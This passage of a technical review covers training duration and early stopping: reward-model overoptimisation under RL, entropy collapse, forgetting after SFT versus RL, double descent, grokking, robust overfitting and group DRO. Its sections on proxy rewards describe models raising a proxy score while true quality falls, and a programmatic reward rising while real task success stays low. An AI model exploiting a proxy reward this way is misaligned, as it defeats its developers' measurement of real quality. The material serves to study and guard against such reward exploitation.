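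For reinforcement learning, the peak comes at ln d = α/β − 1. If α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d of about 2.7, where the gain is 1.36. The constants differ between the methods, and reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence for a similar improvement, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other.

### What moves the peak

A larger proxy reward model allows more optimisation before the gain peaks. In the reinforcement-learning runs, α was nearly the same for every proxy size, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. If β falls from 0.5 to 0.4 in the example, the peak moves from d = 2.7 to 4.5 and the gain at the peak rises from 1.36 to 1.79.

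More human comparisons also help, but training on the same ones repeatedly doesn't. Gao and colleagues found that training a reward model for four epochs instead of one made no difference to the gold score, whereas one epoch on four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were little better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher score, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

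The 2022 study found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the best attainable gain is roughly

σ √(2 · min(K, ln(pM)))

where K is the KL limit, M the number of comparisons, σ the spread of true quality among answers, and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. By this formula, K should grow in step with ln(pM). Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the logarithm by only 6.2, so 500 times as much data justifies only a modest increase in K.

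Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As predicted, the peak gold score rose very slowly with M. For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation, but a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact shape is less certain than the slow growth. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and did no reinforcement learning, so the formula suggests how a KL limit should grow but doesn't give its value in a training run.

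*Direct alignment* methods, which train the language model on the human comparisons themselves instead of using a reward model, still have this problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences standing in for true quality, although a quadratic in d fitted about equally well.

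Collecting new comparisons during training should help more. If a developer covers the same distance d in k equal rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the 2022 formula predicts an extra gain of βd ln k. In the example with β = 0.5 and d = 2.7, four rounds would add 1.9, more than doubling the original gain. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

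### The KL penalty as a form of early stopping

In reinforcement learning, a KL penalty subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward. Gao and colleagues tried several penalty strengths. At any given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but didn't change the gold score. It affected the gold score only by making training settle at a smaller divergence, which had the same effect as stopping an unpenalised run early.

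If early stopping and the penalty are equivalent, early stopping is more convenient, because a developer can pick a stopping point afterwards from saved checkpoints, whereas each penalty strength needs its own run. But Gao and colleagues warn that this equivalence may depend on other training settings. Their algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, also limits how far each update can move the model, which slowed the drift in every run.

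### Training on a single problem

In mathematics and programming, a program can often check whether an answer is right. When it can, there is no reward model to exploit, and further training can keep helping for much longer.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single algebra problem about the wind pressure on a sail. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose from 36.0% to 74.0%, close to the 75.2% reached by training on 1,209 problems.

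The model answered the training problem correctly almost every time before step 100, but its average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose another 3.4 points by step 1,540. When the model was trained on a geometry problem instead, the average rose 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000, also long after training accuracy had levelled off. The model eventually overfit. After about 1,400 steps on the sail problem, its solutions to that problem mixed correct working with multilingual gibberish. Its solutions to the test problems stayed readable, and at step 1,860 it still scored 74% on MATH500.

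In the run on 1,209 problems, the test score stopped improving after about step 1,000 and began to drop while training accuracy was still below its ceiling. Stopping when training accuracy levelled off would therefore have been too late in this run, although it would have been too early in the first case.

Part of the explanation may be that training accuracy never quite reached 100%. The algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of eight answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group average. If all eight are correct, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group. At a success rate of 99%, the chance of at least one error among eight answers is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%. Each training step used 128 copies of the problem, so about ten groups per step would still contain an error for the model to learn from.

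The effect isn't grokking, the delayed improvement that depends heavily on regularisers such as weight decay. When Wang and colleagues removed weight decay and the KL penalty, MATH500 accuracy hardly changed. The bonus for varied answers mattered more, and without it the model improved little after about step 150.

However, much of the gain has little to do with learning mathematics. Wang and colleagues attribute a large part of it, whether training used one problem or many, to the model learning to present its answers in the expected format. The same model reached 63.4% when they trained it only to give varied answers, with no reward for being correct, and 64.4% when they added the usual reward but marked a wrong answer, 929725, as correct. The gain was also much smaller in a model from another family, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, whose average rose from 17.5% to 19.0% after training on the sail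 problem. Since Wang and colleagues chose the best checkpoints by test score, the long runs also had more chances to score well by luck.

### When answers become too alike

Long runs often stall because the model stops generating different approaches. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes this as a feedback loop. Training makes successful answers more probable, so the model samples fewer alternatives and finds fewer new ways to succeed. Further training then reinforces an even narrower set of answers.

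Researchers track this with *entropy*, the average of −ln p over the model's choices, where p is the probability the model gives to each choice. A model that picks equally among four methods has an entropy of 1.39. If it picks one method 97% of the time and each of the others 1%, its entropy is 0.17. *Entropy collapse* is a fall to such low values while the model still has more to learn. According to *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the main cause is reinforcing tokens in better-than-average answers, and the models with the worst collapse also had the least reliable confidence.

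A model's answers can become less varied while its accuracy with one attempt improves. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each problem in a test, and after training it always solves half of them and never solves the rest. Accuracy with one attempt rises from 10% to 50%. With 64 attempts per problem, the base model would solve 99.9% of the problems and the trained model 50%. Yue and colleagues (2025) similarly reported that base models overtook their trained versions when both had many attempts. They concluded that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model find solutions more efficiently, without widening the range of problems it can solve.

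Some loss of variety is avoidable. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), which studied prolonged runs, sampling more randomly during training only delayed the collapse in variety. In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), adjusting the *clipping* limits, which restrict how much one update can change a token's probability, prevented collapse. It also improved results throughout training when the model had several attempts at each problem.

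### Why reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT

Further training can also weaken a model's other abilities, but reinforcement learning seems to do this less than SFT. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with dozens of settings for each method. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, with no KL penalty. When the two methods performed equally well on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while those trained with SFT lost a good deal, especially after mathematics.

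Their explanation is that reinforcement learning starts from answers the model already gives. Suppose a model gives three different correct answers to a question with probabilities of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and wrong answers the other half of the time. Dropping the wrong answers and rescaling the rest gives 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Every correct answer is now twice as probable, so the KL divergence from the original model is ln 2, or 0.69, which is the smallest possible for a model that is always right. An SFT dataset might contain only the third answer, and a model that fits it perfectly has a divergence of ln 20, or 3.0.

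Shenfeld and colleagues then tested whether this distance predicts forgetting. In a small image-classification network, KL divergence on the *new* task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever method they used. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%, which fits Joshi and colleagues' finding that weight distance is a poor guide. For the language models, KL divergence explained 71%, which is still a strong relationship, but other causes may also contribute.

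Two further tests support the explanation. In the small network, SFT on labels constructed to be as close as possible to the original model's predictions caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. On the chemistry questions, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods and found that those using the model's own answers caused less forgetting, whether or not they also penalised wrong answers. A concurrent study by Lai and colleagues had attributed the reduced forgetting to the penalties.

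The theory fits the measurements slightly less well than the paper suggests. The proof concerns a KL divergence averaged over the *trained* model's answers, as in the example above, while the best predictor averages over the *original* model's answers. In the small network, averaging over the trained model's answers predicted almost as well, explaining 93%.

### What reinforcement learning restores after SFT

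Developers commonly run SFT before reinforcement learning. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, tested checkpoints throughout both stages on a card game in which the model must combine four numbers to make 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the OOD test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, which changed the rule without changing how the inputs looked.

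Accuracy under the changed rule peaked early in SFT, at checkpoint 140 of 1,100 for an 11-billion-parameter Llama model and 120 of 800 for Qwen2.5-7B. It then declined while loss and accuracy on held-out games with the original rule kept improving, so ordinary early stopping would have missed the peak.

They then started reinforcement learning from different SFT checkpoints. The table shows a selection of the results for the Qwen model.

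| SFT checkpoint | Original rule, before RL | Changed rule, before RL | Changed rule, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.1% | 19.7% | 16.7% |
| 300 | 32.1% | 17.5% | 13.2% |
| 500 | 32.1% | 15.4% | 18.4% |
| 800 | 46.6% | 14.1% | 19.7% |
| 1,100 | 57.3% | 13.7% | 16.2% |
| 1,200 | 61.1% | 17.5% | 12.0% |
| 1,600 | 67.5% | 12.8% | 9.8% |

Reinforcement learning raised accuracy under the changed rule when it started from any of the eight checkpoints between 400 and 1,100, and lowered it when it started from any of the eight outside that range. With 234 test games, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the consistent pattern is better evidence than any single figure. The best score after reinforcement learning only equalled the best from SFT alone.

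Jin and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning needs a balanced mix of successes and failures. In the Llama experiment, this meant a starting accuracy of about 40% to 80% under the original rule. That range doesn't hold for the Qwen model, where reinforcement learning helped at 32% and did harm at 61%.

They found a similar recovery in a more realistic sequence, with SFT on reasoning examples followed by reinforcement learning on mathematics. The 7-billion-parameter model's average OOD score, here measured on a set of mostly unrelated benchmarks, fell from 55.3% to 51.1% during SFT and recovered to 54.6% after reinforcement learning. A 3-billion-parameter model went from 46.4% to 42.0% and then 43.6%. But both models scored highest before any SFT, so this was recovery from ordinary forgetting, and no early SFT checkpoint would have improved on the original model.

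Reinforcement learning can also badly degrade a model by itself. When Jin and colleagues skipped SFT and trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning alone for 400 steps, its score on a safety benchmark fell from 74.5% to 6.5%, and its score on GPQA fell from 33.9% to 15.2%. Guessing would give about 25% on GPQA's four-option questions, so many of the model's answers may have been unusable. Shenfeld and colleagues started from a model that could already follow instructions, which may be why they saw so little forgetting.

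### Choosing a stopping signal

When the reward is a proxy, its score can't show when to stop training, because it may keep rising while answer quality falls. The most direct check is to have people, or a stronger model that took no part in training, judge answers from saved checkpoints. KL divergence is easier to measure and can serve as a signal between these checks. Its limit needs to be set from earlier runs with the same algorithm and a similar reward model, because the KL divergence at which quality peaks changes when either does.

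When a program can check the answers, accuracy on problems kept out of training is the natural way to tell whether further training helps. A fall in entropy can be a sign of trouble, but entropy should fall somewhat as a model becomes more skilled. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents on long tasks, therefore treats a fall as collapse only when it is sustained and the reward has stopped rising. It then returns to the last checkpoint before the collapse and resumes training with a lower learning rate and a larger bonus for varied answers. Stopping for good at that point would give up improvement that the model could still make.

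A reward computed by a program can still be a proxy if it doesn't measure exactly what the developer wants. In one of Jin and colleagues' runs without adequate SFT, the reward kept rising while the share of games solved stayed low. Held-out problems scored by the same program would not reveal this flaw, so the developer also has to measure success separately from the reward. Neither measure detects whether the model is forgetting other abilities. KL divergence on the new task gives some warning of forgetting without requiring old test data, but for language models it is too imprecise to replace testing those abilities directly.

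## When does training past the point of overfitting improve generalisation?

Training past the point of overfitting helps when a network keeps learning something useful after fitting its training data. The evidence against stopping early comes from two effects. In *double descent*, test error falls, rises and then falls again. In *grokking*, a network that has memorised its training examples learns the rule behind them much later. Both effects are well established in small networks that train for many epochs on small datasets, but the evidence from language-model pre-training is much weaker. Longer training can also replace a general ability with a narrower one.

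### Why test error can peak and fall again as models grow

Researchers first described double descent in terms of model size. In the textbook account, test error follows a U-shaped curve as models grow, falling as they learn real patterns and then rising as they fit noise. Belkin and colleagues argued in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018) that test error can fall again once models grow past the *interpolation threshold*, the size at which they can fit every training example exactly.

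Linear regression shows how this can happen. Take n examples with p independent, normally distributed features, and noise of variance σ² in the labels. When p is less than n − 1, fitting the noise adds on average

σ² · p/(n − p − 1)

to the test error. When p is greater than n + 1, many different weights fit the data exactly. If the method picks the smallest of them, as gradient descent does when it starts from zero, the noise adds

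σ² · n/(p − n − 1).

With 100 examples, the added error is about σ² at 50 features, 10σ² at 90 and 98σ² at 98. Above the threshold, it falls from 100σ² at 102 features to 11σ² at 110 and 0.11σ² at 1,000. Near the threshold, almost no choice of weights fits the data, so the method produces extreme ones. With many more features, it can spread the noise thinly across them.

Extra features can also make generalisation worse. If all 1,000 features mattered equally, the smallest weights that fit 100 examples would miss about 90% of the signal. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, therefore warns that double descent doesn't mean larger models always generalise better. Parameter count can also be a poor measure of complexity. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) estimates how many parameters a network effectively uses on test images and finds that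 this number falls as the network grows past the threshold.

### Double descent during training

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found the same curve in deep networks, and also within single training runs. They trained image classifiers of many widths for up to 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with random wrong labels on some of the training images. The smallest networks kept improving throughout training. Medium-sized networks, which could only just fit the training set by the end, did best when stopped early, because their test error fell and then rose. In large networks, test error fell, rose as the training error approached zero, and fell again.

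To cover both versions, they define a training procedure's *effective model complexity* as the largest number of examples that it can fit with almost no error. A larger network has a higher effective complexity, and so does one that trains for longer. They propose that more complexity can do harm only while this number is close to the size of the training set. On this view, early stopping helps only in a narrow range of model sizes, which is the strongest general claim against it.

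More data can make a model generalise worse if it brings the training set close to the limit of what the model can fit. For this reason, some models in a German-to-English translation task did worse with 18,000 training sentences than with 4,000.

Label noise matters a great deal for double descent during training. Nakkiran and colleagues saw a peak in test error as *model size* grew even without added noise, in translation and on CIFAR-100. But they saw no second descent during training in any of the noise-free settings where they looked for one, including translation. They regard wrong labels as a stand-in for any pattern that the network can't easily express. If so, a hard dataset with clean labels could produce the effect too, though they found no example in their noise-free runs.

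### When a stopping rule ends training too soon

Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, offer a different explanation, in which the data contain useful features that the network learns slowly. Their linear model has noise only in the directions that it learns quickly. A version with just two directions is enough to show the effect. Give the fast direction a curvature of 1, the slow one a curvature of 0.01, and both a true weight of 1. After training time T, the test error is

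e^(−2T) + v(1 − e^(−T))² + e^(−0.02T)

where v is the strength of the noise. The first two terms are the trade-off between signal and noise from Ali and colleagues' formula for early stopping. The third is the signal still to come from the slow direction.

| Noise, v | T = 0.4 | T = 1 | T = 5 | T = 100 | T = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.45 | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.32 | 1.40 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
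| 2 | 1.66 | 1.91 | 2.88 | 2.14 | 2.00 |

With little noise, the error falls throughout training. With moderate noise, it falls to 1.31 at a training time of about 1.2, rises, then falls again, returning to 1.31 at about 10.5 and eventually reaching 0.50. An early-stopping rule with ordinary patience would end training at the first low and miss the second fall. With heavy noise, the error also falls twice, but the second low is higher than the first, so stopping at the first is better.

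Real networks behaved similarly. Stephenson and Lee trained the same kind of image classifier on CIFAR-10 with up to 10% wrong labels, using ten random seeds for each setting. Below 2.5% wrong labels, they saw no double descent at any width. In a network of standard width, test error was lowest at the end of training with 2.5% to 5% wrong labels, but at its first low with 10%. These boundaries aren't universal. Nakkiran and colleagues, who used different training settings, report a case with 10% wrong labels in which test error was lower at the end of training than at the first low.

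A developer may be able to get the benefit without training for longer. Stephenson and Lee took networks from different points in training and replaced the final layer's weights with an estimate of the values they would reach if training never stopped. This removed the second descent, and with noisy labels it gave a lower test error than ordinary training. *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* traces the second descent to parts of the network that learn at different speeds, and reports that rescaling their step sizes makes early stopping work better.

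Choosing the best checkpoint from a long run is safer than stopping when held-out error first rises, because it can't miss a second descent within the run, although it saves no computation. Nakkiran and colleagues note that choosing the best stopping point removes many of the double descent effects they report, but at least one remains, the peak in error across model sizes on CIFAR-100. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) makes a similar point when it questions how much double descent matters in practice.

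### Grokking on modular addition

Grokking is a more extreme case, because test accuracy can start near chance and end near 100%. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, discovered it in networks trained on small tables of arithmetic. One such task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. With a clock of 113 hours, 100 + 30 gives 17. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. A researcher might train a small transformer (the kind of network behind language models) on half of them and test it on the rest. A run that groks goes through three stages:

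1. Training accuracy climbs to 100%, while test accuracy stays near 1 in 113. The network has memorised its half of the table.
2. For a long time neither figure changes much, but the weights keep moving.
3. Test accuracy rises to nearly 100%. The network now computes sums that it has never seen.

A rule that monitors test accuracy would normally stop during the second stage. The change is less sudden inside the network. Nanda and colleagues (2023) worked out how a trained network does modular addition and found that the machinery forms before test accuracy improves. It uses waves, which amount to placing numbers around a circle. To add a and b on a clock with p hours, the network can score each possible answer c by

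cos(2π(a + b − c)/p),

which is highest when c is the correct sum. The same formula works for every pair, so the network doesn't need to store the pairs separately.

Varma and colleagues (2023) explain the delay by the different speeds at which the network learns two solutions and the different sizes of weights they need. The network learns the memorising solution quickly, but that solution needs large weights to produce confident answers. The general rule takes longer to learn but needs smaller weights. Suppose both give a training loss of 0.01, and the squared weights add up to 400 for the memorising solution and 100 for the rule. If weight decay acts like a penalty of 0.001 times that sum, the totals are 0.41 and 0.11. Training therefore keeps shifting the network towards the rule, even when training accuracy can't rise further. Stronger weight decay widens the gap and speeds up the shift,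 unless it is so strong that the network can't learn at all. Without weight decay, the two totals are equal, so this reason for the shift disappears.

Power and colleagues found that the wait is longer with smaller datasets, and the same reasoning suggests why. A memorising solution has to store each example, so its squared weights add up to less when there are fewer examples, while the total for the rule stays about the same. With a quarter of the data, the memorising solution's squared weights might add up to only 100, and weight decay would no longer favour the rule.

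Weight decay can't fully explain grokking, since other researchers have seen it without any explicit regulariser. The starting conditions also matter. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, plot loss against the overall size of the weights. Training loss is typically L-shaped, so it is low whenever the weights are large enough, while test loss is U-shaped and is low only within a narrow range. A network whose weights start too large can therefore fit its training data at once, but its weights may take a long time to shrink to the size that generalises. Using this account, Liu and colleagues produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. The long delay therefore comes at least partly from the training set-up, and a better set-up may reach the same result sooner.

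### A race that small models never enter

A network groks only if it memorises before it generalises. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) measured the speed of each process separately. They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes, mostly on modular division, and recorded how many epochs each took to reach 99% accuracy on unseen problems. To time memorisation alone, they trained the same networks on equally large tables of random answers, which contain no rule to learn.

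Larger networks did both faster, but memorisation sped up more. The table applies their fitted formulas to a clock of 113 hours.

| Parameters | Epochs to memorise | Epochs to generalise |
|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 880 | 170 |
| 300,000 | 51 | 79 |
| 1 million | 7 | 21 |

The smallest of these networks would learn the rule before it could memorise the table, so its test accuracy would rise without a delay. The other two would memorise first and then grok. Across ten clock sizes, the crossing point had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the network size at which grokking actually began, although that size was typically about 32% smaller than predicted.

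The formulas also imply that with enough data, no network of any size would grok consistently. Song and Ye predicted that this would happen beyond a clock size of about 168. They still found some cases of consistent grokking at 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199, so the prediction was roughly right even though it was outside the range they had fitted. This suggests that grokking happens with an intermediate amount of data, small enough to memorise quickly.

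### How much a language model can memorise

Whether a language model falls in that range depends on how much it can store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this by training small GPT-style models on random tokens. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits of information. One sequence doesn't help predict another, so any improvement over guessing must come from memorisation. They trained models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters for a million steps on datasets of different sizes.

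The number of memorised bits rose with dataset size, then levelled off at roughly 3.6 bits per parameter. One model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 sequences. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

They repeated the experiment with carefully deduplicated web text, counting as memorisation only the information a model stored about its training passages beyond what a stronger reference model could predict. Performance on unseen text got worse as the dataset approached the model's capacity, then improved rapidly once the dataset exceeded it. They suggest that a model with no room left for individual passages has to use patterns that passages share. On the largest datasets, models reproduced training passages no more often than unseen ones.

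This improvement is double descent as the *dataset* grows, though the abstract calls it "grokking". The comparison is between models trained on different amounts of text, so it doesn't show that any of them would have improved with longer training on the same text.

The capacity figure does imply that Llama-3-8B was pre-trained on far more text than it could memorise. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits for each of its 15 trillion training tokens. Text that a model predicts with a loss of 2 contains about 2.9 bits per token, so the model could memorise only about one part in 1,500 of its training text.

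Fine-tuning is at the other extreme. By the same estimate, 5,000 answers of 500 tokens contain about 7 million bits, a four-thousandth of Llama-3-8B's capacity, though pre-training will already have used much of that capacity. Models pre-trained on repeated text can also have enough capacity to memorise it. Kim and colleagues' largest model could store about five times the information in its 200 million training tokens, and training it for longer was worthwhile only with much stronger weight decay. All these estimates are rough because they extrapolate from much smaller models trained on random tokens.

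### Does grokking happen during pre-training?

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, report that training past the point of overfitting improves generalisation in a limited sense. They examined ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. For each of four areas (mathematics, code, common sense and science), they took 10,000 passages from the training data and 10,000 test questions. They counted a passage as memorised from the checkpoint at which its loss became low and stayed close to its final value. They briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it so that it could follow instructions.

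They found no *global* grokking, in which a model fits most of its data and later improves on most tests at once. But they also grouped passages by when the loss levelled off and paired each group with similar test questions. Accuracy on those questions rose after the loss had levelled off, which they call *local* grokking. The delay was longer for passages the model had learned later.

During the delay, the model began to send different passages through more similar sequences of experts. The average difference between these routes fell as test accuracy rose, with correlations of −0.93 to −0.98 in the four areas. Validation loss had no consistent relationship with accuracy. Li and colleagues propose tracking the routes to monitor progress with little computation and without running benchmarks.

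The evidence for grokking in OLMoE has several weaknesses. The model trained on most of its text about once, and the loss on a passage could settle before the model had trained on it. Li and colleagues call this "memorisation" but acknowledge that it comes from combining what the model learned elsewhere, which earlier studies might have counted as generalisation. They also focused on questions that the model eventually answered correctly every time, and grouped these by when that began. Accuracy in each group will therefore jump at about that point, whatever the cause. The correlations come from at most ten checkpoints, and any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate strongly.

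The study shows that a model can get better at tasks while its loss on particular passages stays flat, which is a reason to keep testing abilities during pre-training. OLMoE wasn't overfitting, though, so the study isn't evidence that a model that has started to overfit will recover if training continues.

### When longer training removes an ability

The solution a model learns more slowly can be the less general one. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on synthetic data that allowed two strategies. A model could use *in-context learning*, which means picking up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to the weights, or *in-weights learning*, which means recalling the answer from training. In-context learning appeared first, then faded as in-weights learning took over, and the training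 loss fell throughout.

As with forgetting in fine-tuning, validation loss doesn't reveal the decline, because both strategies answer correctly on data like the training data. The decline shows up only when the prompt contains something new, such as a familiar item with an unfamiliar label, so stopping in time requires testing on such prompts.

Singh and colleagues found the effect across a range of model sizes and datasets, which led them to ask how far developers should overtrain small models. They also suggest that L2 regularisation may preserve in-context learning and make early stopping unnecessary. A 2025 follow-up, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, argues that the two strategies share parts of the network, so they help each other develop as well as compete.

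This fading is probably less likely with natural text, because much of the information that helps predict the next word appears only in the prompt, such as the name of a character introduced a page earlier. A model can't recall that information from training. Recall was enough for the synthetic data, and it might also be enough for a narrow fine-tuning dataset that repeats the same facts.

### What separates recovery from decline

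Whether training past the point of overfitting helps depends first on the amount of data. With plenty of fresh text per parameter, a model generalises without memorising first, so there is no overfitting to recover from. Recovery is possible only when the model can fit its whole training set, and even then, training on a very small set may not push the model beyond memorising. On modular addition, *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) finds that double descent across model sizes tends to appear when there is less training data.

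Label noise matters most at intermediate levels. Correcting or removing bad labels is usually a better use of effort than continuing to train on them, because with clean labels there is no need to wait for test error to fall a second time. Regularisation can also shorten or remove that wait by favouring solutions with small weights from the start.

Whether longer training helps also depends on which solution the model ends up using. Training favours the one with the lowest loss plus any penalty, which may not be the one the developer wants. In modular addition, the model ends up using the rule because the rule needs smaller weights. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, it ends up relying on recall, which is useless for new labels.

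A developer can't tell from a rising validation curve which of these cases applies, but can find out by continuing one pilot run well past the curve's first low, saving checkpoints and testing them for the ability that matters. Training for several times the usual number of epochs may be practical with a small fine-tuning dataset, but even a long pilot can't rule out an improvement that would have come later.

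## Does early stopping help on unfamiliar or adversarial inputs?

Early stopping clearly helps image classifiers trained to resist adversarial inputs if the developer chooses the checkpoint by its accuracy under attack. When a model has learned a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs, stopping early can help or do serious harm, depending on how much weight training gives to the rare examples that contradict the shortcut. There is very little direct evidence either way for current language models.

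### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training lowers the loss on each example as it stands. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst altered version of each example, which makes it a min-max problem:

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over δ in Δ of ℓ(f(xᵢ + δ; θ), yᵢ) ]

Here f is the network, θ its weights, xᵢ an input, yᵢ its correct label, ℓ the loss and δ the attacker's change to the input, which must come from an allowed set Δ. For small photographs, a common limit lets the attacker change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

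A linear classifier shows why such small changes matter. If its score is w·x and the attacker can move every value by up to ε, the worst change lowers the score by

ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … ).

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values. With weights of average size 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the attacker can lower the score by 0.96, although changing each value contributes only about 0.0003 on average. Deep networks have no such formula, so adversarial training searches for a harmful δ at every step, which makes it much slower than ordinary training.

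### Robust overfitting in image classifiers

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, measured robust error, the percentage of test images that a classifier gets wrong under attack, during long runs of adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, robust error fell sharply just after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100 of 200. It then rose for the rest of training while the loss on attacked training images kept falling, a pattern they call *robust overfitting*.

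The table compares the checkpoint with the lowest robust error and the end of training. Ordinary error is the error on unaltered images.

| Dataset | Robust error, best checkpoint | Robust error, end | Ordinary error, best checkpoint | Ordinary error, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
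| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |

On the first three datasets, ordinary error fell slightly while robust error rose by 7 to 8 points. A developer who watched only ordinary error would have kept the last checkpoint. Ordinary error doesn't measure robustness, because a network may label a photograph correctly and still change its answer after a tiny alteration. On ImageNet, ordinary error rose too, so the damage would have been easier to notice.

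Rice and colleagues conclude that plain adversarial training with early stopping can match nearly all the gains from the newer algorithms of the time. TRADES, then a leading method, had a published robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10. With the same architecture and attack, the best checkpoint from plain adversarial training reached 42.3%. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES themselves, its robust error rose from 44.1% at the best checkpoint to 50.6% at the end of training, so the published result had also depended on stopping early.

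The checkpoints in these comparisons were chosen by their test results, which slightly understates their error. To avoid this, Rice and colleagues trained a smaller network with 1,000 training images set aside, and chose the checkpoint by its robust error on those images. That checkpoint's test error was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the best checkpoint in the run.

Other regularisers were not a substitute for early stopping. At its best strength, an L2 penalty left the smaller network with a robust error of 55.2% at the end of training. Cutout and mixup, which alter the training images, left it at 48.8% and 49.1%. Only adding extra images labelled by another classifier improved much on early stopping, and it reached its best error, 40.2%, only when combined with early stopping. By contrast, for language models pre-trained on scarce text, strong weight decay and longer training beat stopping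 early.

Wider networks had lower robust error, but at every width the error was higher at the end of training than at the best checkpoint. Any second descent like the one Nakkiran and colleagues saw in ordinary training was therefore not enough to bring the error in these long runs back down to its earlier minimum.

### Shortcuts and the worst-off group

A shortcut is a pattern that gives the right answer for most training examples but doesn't hold in general. In the Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so a classifier can do well by using the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

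Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divided training examples into groups according to the label and the shortcut. They then compared ordinary training, which minimises the average loss, with *group DRO* (distributionally robust optimisation), which minimises

max over groups g of L_g(θ),

where L_g is the average loss in group g. This has the same min-max form as adversarial training, with the worst group in place of the worst alteration. The table shows accuracy on the worst group in the test set. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and the shortcut is gender. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge how two sentences relate, and the shortcut is to treat words such as "never" as a sign of contradiction.

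| Dataset | Ordinary training, full run | Ordinary training, stopped early | Group DRO, full run | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 6.7% | 76.9% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 25.0% | 41.1% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.0% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

Group DRO did best with early stopping on all three datasets. A large network can fit every training example, including the rare ones, which brings its loss close to zero in every group. Both objectives are then nearly minimised, so group DRO has nothing left to correct, even though the network may still fail on new examples from the rare group. When training stops before this point, lower loss in one group comes with higher loss in another, and group DRO gives priority to the group with the highest loss.

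A much stronger L2 penalty worked almost as well on the image datasets, with worst-group accuracies of 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA. The penalty didn't help BERT, the early language model that Sagawa and colleagues used for MultiNLI.

With ordinary training, early stopping greatly reduced worst-group accuracy on both image datasets. The early-stopped Waterbirds model still averaged 93.8% test accuracy, so the drop would have been hard to detect from the usual validation score.

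### Why longer fine-tuning can help

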